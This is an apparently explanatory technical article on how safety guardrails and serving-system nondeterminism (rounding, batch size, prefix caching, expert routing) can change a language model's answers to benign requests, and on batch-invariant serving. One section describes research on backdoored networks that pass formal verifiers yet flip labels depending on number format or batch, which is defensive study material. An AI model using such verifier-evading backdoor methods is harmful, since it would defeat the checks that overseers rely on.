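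The first is that zero times infinity is not zero in floating-point arithmetic. DSAS uses the blending rule h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h). When a hard gate sets g = 0, the program may still compute the steered version T(h) before discarding it. The largest finite number in float16 is 65,504, so if computing T(h) involves 300 × 300 = 90,000, the result becomes infinity. Multiplying infinity by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and adding NaN to h also gives NaN. The next layer then mixes this value into the rest of the activation, which ruins the answer to a request that the gate had classified as safe.

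The second exception is much milder. Floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, and −0 + 0 gives +0. If an activation contains −0 and the masked push at that position is +0, the addition flips the sign bit. The two zeros compare as equal, and a transformer's later multiplications and additions will almost always produce the same results from either. The output text should therefore stay the same, even though the activation is no longer bit-identical.

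### Hooks that change the arithmetic

Even a gate that only reads activations can change the model's numbers. GPUs save time by fusing several operations into one, which keeps intermediate results out of main memory. A hook that reads one of those results forces the GPU to write it to memory, often at lower precision.

Suppose a fused operation multiplies two numbers to get 1.003, adds 0.002, and only then rounds the result to bfloat16. The sum is 1.005, which rounds to 1.0078. If a hook makes the GPU store the product in bfloat16 before the addition, 1.003 rounds to 1. Adding 0.002 then gives 1.002, which also rounds to 1.

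Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured this effect with a tool that copies activations without changing them. They ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on vLLM with hooks in different places. Copying the query and key vectors, which attention uses to calculate its weights, changed the model's output in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. Copying at most other positions, including the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward network, left the output bit-identical. In this setup, a gate such as FGAS, which reads feed-forward outputs, would therefore read from a position where copying does not change the output. Another model or compiler might fuse different operations, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each model and compiler.

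Turning a tool off may not restore the original arithmetic. Blum and colleagues note that some of their tools break fused operations, and that their system can't yet put the fused versions back when those tools are inactive.

Hooks can also merge numbers that the serving system stores separately. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Vitenko (2026) explains in *VERS* that vLLM stores the latest result and the earlier total as separate tensors (arrays of numbers). Steering the residual stream requires their sum, so Vitenko's hook edits the sum.

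A hook can change the tensors even when its push is zero, because rounding can lose information when the hook adds them together and then separates them. Suppose the earlier total is 256 and the latest result is 0.5. Neighbouring bfloat16 values just above 256 are 2 apart, so the sum, 256.5, rounds to 256. If the hook adds a push of zero and then subtracts the earlier total to recover the latest result, it gets 0 instead of 0.5. A later operation that adds the two tensors in higher precision would then get 256 instead of 256.5. A safer hook uses the sum only to calculate the push, then adds the push to one of the tensors by selection, so that both stay unchanged when the gate is inactive.

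The choice of baseline can hide these effects. In one experiment, Vitenko compared a steered model only with a base run in the same steering code. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the steering vector, but any change caused by the hook would appear in both runs, so a test of output identity needs a baseline without the hook.

A guardrail can affect requests just by occupying memory. Blum and colleagues installed a set of sparse autoencoders that took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. The server handled about 35 requests at once while the autoencoders were active, and about 50 after it switched them off and reclaimed their memory. On servers where rounding depends on batch size, this difference alone could change some answers.

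### Random draws and stored vectors

Some gates use random numbers, for example to test several randomly altered copies of a prompt. If such a gate shares a generator with the model, it shifts the model's later draws, as in the toy model that drew 0.90 instead of 0.30. If all users share one generator, a draw for one user's gate can also change another user's answer. The developer can avoid this by giving the gate its own generator. The problem doesn't arise under greedy decoding.

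Stored vectors are harder to handle because they can outlast the request that triggered the guardrail. Suppose a user asks a dangerous question, the gate fires, and the steered model refuses. The user then asks for the capital of France, and the gate stays off. The new answer still depends on the refusal, because attention reads the vectors the model stored during steering.

There are two ways to compare this second answer with the base model's. If the base model handles the whole conversation, it may have answered the dangerous question, so the two conversations have already diverged. If the base model instead receives the same transcript, including the refusal, the texts match but the stored vectors differ. The proof applies only if the server discards the steered vectors and processes the transcript again without steering. Even then, the wording may differ from the base model's, as Verma's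 tests of prefix caching suggest.

Serving software sometimes recomputes vectors, for example when it runs short of memory. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that steered models through hooks in vLLM, and warns that recomputing the cache rebuilds the model's internal representations without the steering. Two users could therefore have the same conversation and get different answers to the last question if the server recomputed the vectors for only one of them.

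Prefix caching can also spread steered vectors between users. If the server looks up stored vectors by text alone, a benign request could receive vectors from a request that had triggered the guardrail. To prevent this, the server must also record which guardrail settings produced each vector. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't yet apply different tools to requests that share a stored opening.

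### A theorem from neural network repair

Researchers proved a related result for small neural networks before conditional guardrails for language models became common. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that corrects a network's output on a faulty input by adding a small patch network without changing the original weights.

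REASSURE applies to networks built from linear operations and the ReLU function, σ(x) = max(x, 0). Each ReLU is either on or off, and the inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form a linear region, within which the network is a linear function. REASSURE finds the region A that contains the faulty input, then the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes every output in A acceptable.

Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should give an output between 0 and 2:

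f(x) = σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + σ(2x₁ − x₂)

At (0.9, 0.9), the two terms are 1.7 and 0.9, so the output is 2.6, which is too high. Both ReLUs are on, so A is the region where x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and 2x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero. The correction is p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂. It equals −0.9 at the faulty input, which lowers the output to 1.7.

To confine the correction to A, the patch needs a gate. A set of linear conditions defines the region, and for each one the method calculates

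g(s, γ) = σ(γs + 1) − σ(γs)

where s is positive if the input satisfies the condition and negative if it violates it. In exact arithmetic, g is 1 when s is zero or more, and falls to 0 when s reaches −1/γ. The parameter γ controls how steep the fall is. A further ReLU combines these values into one number G, which is 1 inside A and 0 for any input that violates some condition by at least 1/γ. In the example, the repaired network is

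f(x) + σ(p(x) + G − 1) − σ(−p(x) + G − 1)

When G is 1, the last two terms add up to p(x). When G is 0, both are zero, because p(x) always lies between −1 and 1.

The patch can still change the outputs for inputs just outside A. At (0.9, 0.04), the first ReLU is inactive by a margin of 0.02, and the original output is 1.76. With γ = 10, G is 0.8 and the patch subtracts 0.27, giving 1.49, which is still acceptable. With γ = 100, G is 0 and the output stays at 1.76.

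The theorem says that there is a positive number Γ such that, for every γ of at least Γ:

- the repaired network gives exactly the original output on every linear region that does not touch A;
- every neighbouring region whose outputs were all acceptable before the repair still has only acceptable outputs.

The first part of the theorem proves exact output identity. The proof assumes finitely many regions, so that with a large enough γ the fall from 1 to 0 fits between A and the regions that don't touch it. In the two-input example, all four linear regions meet at (0.2, 0.4), so they all touch A and only the second part of the theorem applies.

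The theorem doesn't give a value for Γ, and Fu and Li leave the search for a lower bound on γ to future work. A developer can't simply choose an enormous γ, because the gate relies on (γs + 1) − γs being 1. 32-bit single-precision numbers can't represent every whole number above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). With γ = 20,000,000 and s = 0.9, γs is 18,000,000, and adding 1 has no effect after rounding, so the difference is 0. At the faulty input (0.9, 0.9), the gate would then turn off and the output would return to 2.6, undoing the repair without changing the other outputs.

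REASSURE worked well on small networks. In one experiment, Fu and Li removed 100 watermarks, which are images with planted labels, from a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed at 96.8%, and the average change in its outputs was zero to three decimal places. A competing method that edits weights reduced the accuracy to 5.1%.

For a larger image network with about 650,000 neurons, the patch attaches to a late hidden layer. This makes the calculation manageable, but the guarantee covers regions of that layer's activations, not regions of the input. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after the network was repaired on 50 images.

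The theorem relies on linear regions, so it doesn't extend to modern language models, which are not piecewise linear. Their attention layers multiply activations by one another and apply the softmax function to the results, and their normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their size. The theorem also covers only a single calculation in exact arithmetic, while a language model runs once for every token, usually with 16-bit numbers.

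### The network and the program that runs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a property proved for a neural network in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer runs the network. The paper studies verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of networks, in this case that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label. The verifiers' proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks that pass this verification but misbehave in computer arithmetic.

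A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a network's answers. One version, added to a network that recognises handwritten digits, detects whether the computer is using 32-bit or 64-bit numbers by calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit numbers also give 1. With 32-bit numbers, the first addition rounds back to 2²⁴, so the answer is 0. One network with a backdoor labelled 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

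Other versions detect the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then adding 2⁵³ and subtracting it, gives 512. Starting with 2⁵³ gives 0 instead, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. The order depends partly on what is fastest, so it can vary with the software, the processor and the number of inputs in a batch. One of the networks, run on a GPU with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

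The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed both the backdoor that detects the number format and the hardest of the three that detect the order of addition. That last backdoor never activated in the eight environments where they ran the network, though another could activate it.

These networks were built to deceive, and rounding rarely has such dramatic effects in an ordinary network. But output identity is much stricter than keeping the same label, so much smaller differences can break it. For example, a proof in exact arithmetic would show that the idle autoencoder of O'Brien and colleagues, with its correction term, changes nothing, but rounding can still introduce changes.

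A useful proof must therefore cover the program that actually runs, including its number format, order of operations and compiled code. Szász and colleagues expect any practical verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment. A verifier can account for each rounding if the environment always performs the same operations in the same order. If the order can vary, the verifier must allow for every possible order. They suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is known or likely to exist.

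The induction proof for a hard gate avoids much of this difficulty because both programs produce the same rounding errors, so their size doesn't need to be calculated. Someone must still check that the compiled programs perform the same operations when the gate is off. Reading the Python source is not enough, since the compiler may fuse or reorder operations after a developer adds a hook.

The check is simpler if the server keeps an unmodified copy of the serving program and sends it every request that doesn't trigger the gate. If the gate is a separate classifier, it can run on the prompt first and send the request to either the guarded or the unmodified copy. If the gate reads the model's activations, the guarded copy can process the prompt first and the unmodified copy can start again from the text when the gate stays off, but the server then processes most prompts twice. Either setup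 works only if the gate decides before the answer begins and the unmodified copy gives repeatable results.

When a program can give different results on the same input, no guardrail can be expected to keep its outputs exactly identical. Szász and colleagues define the output of such a program as the set of all results with a nonzero chance of occurring. If the guardrail doesn't change the untriggered program or its environment, this set and the probability of each result stay the same. This is distribution identity, the strongest standard available when results are not repeatable.

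### Proving that benign requests never trigger the gate

The induction proof doesn't show that the gate stays off for benign requests. To prove that, a developer would need a definition of "benign" precise enough for a program to apply.

Such definitions exist for some systems. Fu and Li also repaired a network that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. One of its rules applies when another aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left, which they defined as both of the aircraft's position coordinates being between 10 and 5,000 and its angle being between −π and −π/2. A computer can check whether any input meets these conditions, so a proof can cover every input that does.

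No comparable set of inequalities defines which requests to a language model are benign. A nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question about the effects of a poison. If the gate receives only the text, it must treat the two alike, so it will either miss the poisoner's request or trigger on the nurse's. If a developer defined a request as benign whenever the gate stays off, then no gate, however bad, would ever trigger on a benign request.

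A fixed list of benign prompts removes the need for a general definition of "benign." If a gate decides once, from the prompt alone, and the system is repeatable, one run per prompt shows whether the gate fires. A per-token gate's decisions also depend on the generated text, so under sampling, a run proves the result only for the seed it used. Both proofs cover only the prompts on the list.

A proof can cover more cases if it is about activations instead of requests. Suppose a gate fires when w·h + b exceeds a limit, and a benign prompt's activation h scores 10 below the limit. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5, so moving h by a distance d can raise the score by at most 5d. The gate therefore stays off for every activation within a distance of 2. But the developer still has to show that other benign prompts produce activations within that distance. That proof must account for every layer before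 the gate, and Szász and colleagues note that exact verification is already NP-complete for much simpler ReLU networks.

The first proof is useful even without a definition of "benign". If its assumptions hold, an answer can differ from the base model's only if the gate fired. A developer who records every request on which the gate fires therefore has a complete list of the requests whose answers might have changed, and people need to judge only whether those requests were benign.

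## Why can a model answer the same request differently with no guardrail at all?

The proof for a hard gate assumes that the base program always computes the same numbers from the same state. On an ordinary server this assumption usually fails, even under greedy decoding. The server processes many users' requests together, and how it rounds the numbers for one request depends on how many others it is handling.

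### Why the order of additions matters

Some of the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built relied on how rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains this with decimal numbers that keep only three significant digits. This format can hold 1,230 and 23.4, but it rounds their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250.

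Suppose a computer that uses this format calculates 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which it stores as 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it stores as 1,240.

In the number formats that computers use, the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added first or second, each small number is lost to rounding, and the total is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result for these three numbers. Longer sums can still differ, and a language model adds thousands of products to compute a single activation.

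### How one rounding step changes an answer

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding selected "know". In another run of the same request, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it selected "have".

A rounding error could probably remove even a lead of almost six percentage points. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.133, or e^0.125, so the two logits were 0.125 apart. Top logits often lie between 16 and 32, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are also exactly 0.125 apart. The lead was therefore probably the smallest the format could represent in that range.

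After the first token that differs, the two runs continue from different texts. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the vectors a model stores for attention when it processes a request in a batch with those from a fixed reference run. The gap between the two sets stayed small and didn't measurably grow until the first different token. At that token, it jumped by a factor of 12 to 82 in the final layer, depending on the model and the type of vector.

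How often this happens depends on how common near-ties are. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap g between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about 1 in 10,000. If a change of hardware shifts the gap by Δ, the chance that the top token changes is

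p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

where E is the average over the shifts that occur. The factor of ½ is there because only a shift in one direction closes the gap. For small x, P(g < x) is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

In bfloat16, the median shift between two kinds of GPU was 0.063. If that is the typical shift and ρ is 0.1, p is about 0.3% per token. The chance that a 300-token answer changes somewhere is then 1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about 60%. The researchers' predictions from this formula were typically 1.5 times the observed values. Because p is proportional to the shift, arithmetic ten times as precise makes changed tokens a tenth as common but doesn't eliminate them.

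Chu and colleagues found that running a request in a larger batch changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models and three sets of problems, counting only positions up to the first difference. In four of the models, the two tokens that differed were always among the top three candidates.

### Threads or batches?

A long-standing explanation for these differences is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of the additions depends on tiny differences in timing. Yuan and colleagues and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) both give this explanation.

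Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish is mostly not why generated text varies. Some GPU operations do use atomic adds, whose results can depend on that order, but a forward pass, in which the model processes its input once through all its layers, typically contains none. In the lab's example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, even though many threads run each time. An entire forward pass is also repeatable if the server processes exactly the same batch of requests.

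The batch size varies. When a server handles many requests at once, it can keep every GPU core busy by giving each one a complete sum. When it handles only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. In the three-digit example, a single core working from left to right gets 1,230. If one core takes 1,230 and another takes the two 4s, the combined total is 1,240. Each method is repeatable, but the batch size determines which one the server uses.

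Users can't see or control how busy the server is. The server's load sets the batch size, which sets the order of the additions, and that order affects the answer. In the post's terms, ordinary serving software lacks batch invariance.

Later tests support this diagnosis. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found bit-identical results whenever the hardware model, software, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a server handled one request at a time with prefix caching off, and repeated runs reproduced every token and reported probability in all ten configurations. If thread timing were the main cause, these runs should have differed.

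Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that serving software also chooses kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, and sets their options according to the batch. For instance, when several GPUs share a model, the method for adding up their partial results depends on how much data they must exchange for the batch. Two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently, so an answer can change when the software switches from one to the other.

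### One question, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long and used greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two of the 1,000 answers picked at random therefore had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

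The researchers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the threads still ran concurrently and the arithmetic still involved rounding.

### The effect on accuracy and answer length

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They tested each model in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and repeated the tests in three number formats.

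The table shows results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones. The length column gives the standard deviation of output length across set-ups, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| Number format | AIME'24: standard deviation of accuracy | AIME'24: standard deviation of length | MATH500: problems whose text varied | MATH500: average position of first difference |
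|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 99.6% | Token 65 |
| float16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 86.0% | Token 395 |
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 5.8% | Token 1,826 |

The paper's summary describes the first result as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but across the six set-ups that used A100 GPUs, bfloat16 accuracy on AIME'24 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 correct answers. With two A100s, changing only the batch size from 8 or 16 to 32 reduced the number of correct answers from 14 to 11.

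These swings are large partly because the test is small. On MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.04 points, even though the text of nearly every answer varied. With hundreds of problems, most gains and losses cancel out.

The two models without reasoning were steadier on AIME'24. In bfloat16, their accuracy had a standard deviation of under two points, and their answer lengths varied by 119 and 211 tokens. They also had less room to vary, because the researchers limited them to 2,048 tokens but allowed the reasoning models 32,768.

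### What else can change an answer

The NeurIPS study varied both the hardware and the batch size, but Xin and colleagues later changed only the load on one server. They sent it the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems with Qwen3-30B and on 484 with Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on 33 and 16 problems, respectively, and each model's accuracy varied by at most 0.3 percentage points.

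Even at a fixed batch size, the mix of requests in a batch can change a model's answer. Cooper and colleagues used batches of 32 and repeated each test with different seeds, which changed how the requests were grouped while decoding stayed greedy. On the same GPU, between 6% and 25% of the paired answers differed for ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, and none differed for the other two. Between different types of GPU, 31% to 100% of problems produced different texts.

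Outputs in their experiments also differed for a reason unrelated to rounding. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so running the same test on two different days changes the prompt. This alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts, until the researchers held the date constant.

Past requests can affect an answer through prefix caching. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, attention software adds numbers in blocks of 32 tokens, so a 128-token text fills four blocks. If the server has already cached the first 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first part and two for the second, so it groups the additions differently.

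*Same Request, Different Answer* compared cached and recomputed processing on 80 multi-turn tasks in which a model used software tools. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 16-bit precision, the outputs differed in 37.4% of the tasks. With the weights compressed to four bits, which many people do to run models on their own machines, they differed in 82.5%. Near-ties between the top two tokens were only slightly more common in the compressed models, but caching shifted the gap between those tokens by much more than it did in 16-bit precision.

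### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Routing is a second place where a tiny difference can have a large effect. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that rounding can change which experts are chosen, so the token passes through different weights.

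*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the order in which a model adds numbers can change the story it writes. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses six routed experts per token and adds up their outputs, which can be done in 720 orders. Zhu kept everything else at one layer fixed and tried every order on a Chinese prompt that means "A friend called yesterday". Swapping the first two outputs made no difference, which left 360 distinct cases. The story turned to layoffs in 202 of them, to hiring in 113 and to something else in 45.

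This experiment shows what can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens on real servers. Zhu deliberately used a coarse rounding scheme. Another scheme that matched the program's normal arithmetic gave the same text for every order tested.

In some of these models, the other requests in a batch could change the answer to a request even if the server's arithmetic were exact. *DiFR* (2025) points out that an expert may have a limit on how many tokens it accepts, so the experts available to one user's token can depend on other users' tokens. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes a routing method that deliberately depends on the batch. It guarantees each token its highest-ranked experts but chooses the rest based on the batch, so that the server has fewer experts to load.

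Some 8-bit formats also make rounding depend on the other requests in the batch, in any kind of model. The server divides all the activations in a batch by a shared scale before rounding them, so an unusually large activation in one user's request changes how everyone else's activations are rounded.

### How a guardrail can change answers it doesn't act on

A guardrail can affect all these conditions, so it can change a benign answer even when its gate stays off for that request. Suppose a server splits each sum between two cores whenever it is handling fewer than 32 requests. If it receives 33 requests and the guardrail blocks two, the server splits the sums for the remaining 31, which may change some of their answers.

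The effect of blocking one request can last for many forward passes. On each pass, a server processes one token for every answer in progress, often along with parts of newly arrived prompts (*RaMP*, 2026). A blocked request that would have received a 500-token answer is therefore missing from about 500 passes. Steering a model towards a short refusal has much the same effect, because the request leaves the batch early.

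Other designs change the batches in different ways:

- A guard model that checks prompts first delays each request, which then joins a different batch.
- A guard model that shares a GPU with the main model takes up memory, as Blum and colleagues' autoencoders did, which leaves less room for simultaneous requests and for the prefix cache.
- A server that moves triggered requests into a separate batch makes the original batch smaller.

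A guard model can change benign answers in this way even if it never flags anything, so a better gate would not remove differences caused by delays or memory use.

They also weaken the fallback of distribution identity, which requires that the guardrail not change the program's environment. Suppose the Feynman prompt led to "New York City" only when fewer than 32 requests were in progress, which happened 0.8% of the time. If a guardrail reduced the load so that this happened 1.6% of the time, "New York City" would appear twice as often. Most guardrails would probably cause smaller shifts than normal changes in traffic do, and there is no obvious reason for the new answers to be worse than the old ones.

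No published study appears to have measured how often a guardrail changes benign answers through batching. The closest evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested whether batch conditions alone can change whether a model refuses. In the first experiment, with three small models, automatic scoring flagged changes on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ability tests. Kadadekar checked 63 flagged cases by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies an overall rate of about 0.16%.

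In a larger test of 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model. Models switched from answering to refusing 159 times and from refusing to answering 81 times. Another experiment varied which requests shared a batch and found no overall effect. But it could only have detected a difference of at least 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

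Kadadekar also reran 55 of the most sensitive cases. The result changed in 22 of them on ordinary vLLM and in none with batch-invariant kernels. All these figures count changes in how a response was scored, such as from an answer to a refusal. Changes in wording are much more common. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K results, the load changed the text on more than 20 problems for every one on which it changed the final answer.

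## What does it take to make a serving system repeatable?

Server load changes a model's answers because it affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Engineers can fix that order inside every kernel, generate tokens quickly and then recompute them in a fixed order, or always give the GPU batches of the same size. These methods usually slow the system down, and none of them makes a model's answers the same on every machine.

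### Fixing the order of additions

Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman by replacing the kernels for normalisation (which rescales activations), matrix multiplication and attention, three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

To multiply two matrices, a GPU divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. Suppose the output is 1,024 by 1,024 and each tile is 128 by 128. That makes 64 tiles, but one version of Nvidia's H100 GPU has 114 cores, so 50 would be idle. An ordinary library may therefore split every sum in two to use more cores, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size for every batch and never splits a sum, even if some cores are idle. For normalisation, one core similarly adds up each token's whole row of numbers.

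The lab reports that its matrix multiplication kernel is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger slowdown on one of the matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the standard kernel's 527 trillion. Besides never splitting sums, the batch-invariant kernel didn't use some features of newer GPUs.

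Attention is harder because each new token in a long text requires a long sum, which would be very slow on a single core. Ordinary software divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 stored tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one load and two pieces of 500 at another. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so the same text always gives pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. Its kernel also stores the vectors for new tokens before attention begins, so the pieces don't depend on how much of the text was already in the cache.

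With all these changes, a server took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

Xin and colleagues later recovered most of the lost speed. Their system, Detent, keeps fast kernels that are batch-invariant as long as their settings stay the same. It finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel (six for Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs) and sets them to constants before the server starts. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the built-in repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

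The best values depend on the traffic, and changing them can change the text. If a developer installs a guardrail and retunes the server at the same time, some benign answers may change because of the tuning.

### What vLLM's mode supports

vLLM offers batch invariance as a setting for the whole server. Its documentation page, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as a beta. It supports Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, three types of AMD Instinct GPU, and Intel GPUs that can run Triton, a language for writing kernels. The developers have tested it on a list of models that includes DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They warn that it may reduce speed but don't say by how much.

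When several GPUs share a model, the mode adds their partial results in a fixed order. It doesn't yet support this for blocks of data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, because the server might switch between two methods of addition as the batch size changes. With 16-bit numbers, that excludes models whose number of activation values isn't divisible by 8. All the models on the list meet the requirement.

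It matters whether a model is on vLLM's list. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of logits bit for bit on one H200 GPU, varying the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server processed a prompt, and the use of the prefix cache. It also compared the logits for text the server was generating with those for the same text given as a prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, which is on the list, all 784 comparisons matched. With Gemma3-4B, which is not, and the same attention kernel, only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches matched, and none of the 90 between chunk sizes did.

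One reason is that some of Gemma's layers let a token attend only to a limited window of recent text. The kernel uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether to apply this limit, and the decision also affects its tile size. One user's long prompt can therefore change how the GPU rounds another user's numbers, even in batch-invariant mode. Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug, but a developer who wants bit-identical outputs can't assume that batch-invariant mode will produce them.

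Their own engine, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof. One part shows that scheduling and caching give each request the right inputs, and the other shows that the kernels perform the same operations on those inputs in the same order. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but processed prompts more slowly. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected. It also covers only repeatability, which an engine could achieve even with wrong outputs, such as zero for every logit.

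### Generating first and checking afterwards

In most of these systems, if one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, every request in the batch must use the slower, batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues measured the effect on SGLang. The server generated 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the rate fell to about 415, which they report as a 56% drop.

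This was an unfavourable case on an early version of the mode. In tests with 4,096 requests, the mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Xin and colleagues found that it ran 1.76 times as fast on a newer version of SGLang.

Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same. The checking pass always processes the same number of tokens, padding the input if necessary, so it is repeatable.

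Suppose the checker handles four tokens at a time and the last confirmed word of an answer is "born". (For simplicity, each word here is one token.)

1. The fast kernels continue with "in", "New" and "York".
2. The checker processes "born", "in", "New" and "York" together and computes the token that should follow each one. It gets "in" after "born", and "Queens" after "in".
3. The first token matches, so LLM-42 keeps "in". The second doesn't, so it replaces "New" with "Queens" and discards everything after it.
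4. The fast kernels continue from "Queens".

If all three tokens had matched, LLM-42 would have kept them and added the checker's fourth. Each check therefore produces at least one new token, and the user receives only checked tokens. The checker's vectors also replace those that the fast kernels stored for attention, because small differences could change a later token.

The first token needs no check because LLM-42 doesn't mix a prompt with other requests in arbitrary batches. A steering guardrail would have to run in both the fast pass and the checking pass, or the checker would replace the steered tokens with unsteered ones.

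Checking 256 tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently than checking 32, but one early mismatch can waste most of the 256. In one test, LLM-42 had to recompute 46.41% of tokens with 256-token checks and 6.81% with 32-token checks. To limit recomputation and still use the GPU efficiently, LLM-42 checks short stretches of several answers together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

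In the test with one repeatable request out of eleven, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary serving. Its advantage is smaller when every request must be repeatable, as in a guardrail test, though Gond and colleagues still found it faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on all but one workload. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels. In its tests, LLM-42 discarded 17.94% of the fast tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45.41% with a mixture-of-experts model. The rate may be higher for the second model because rounding can send a token to different experts.

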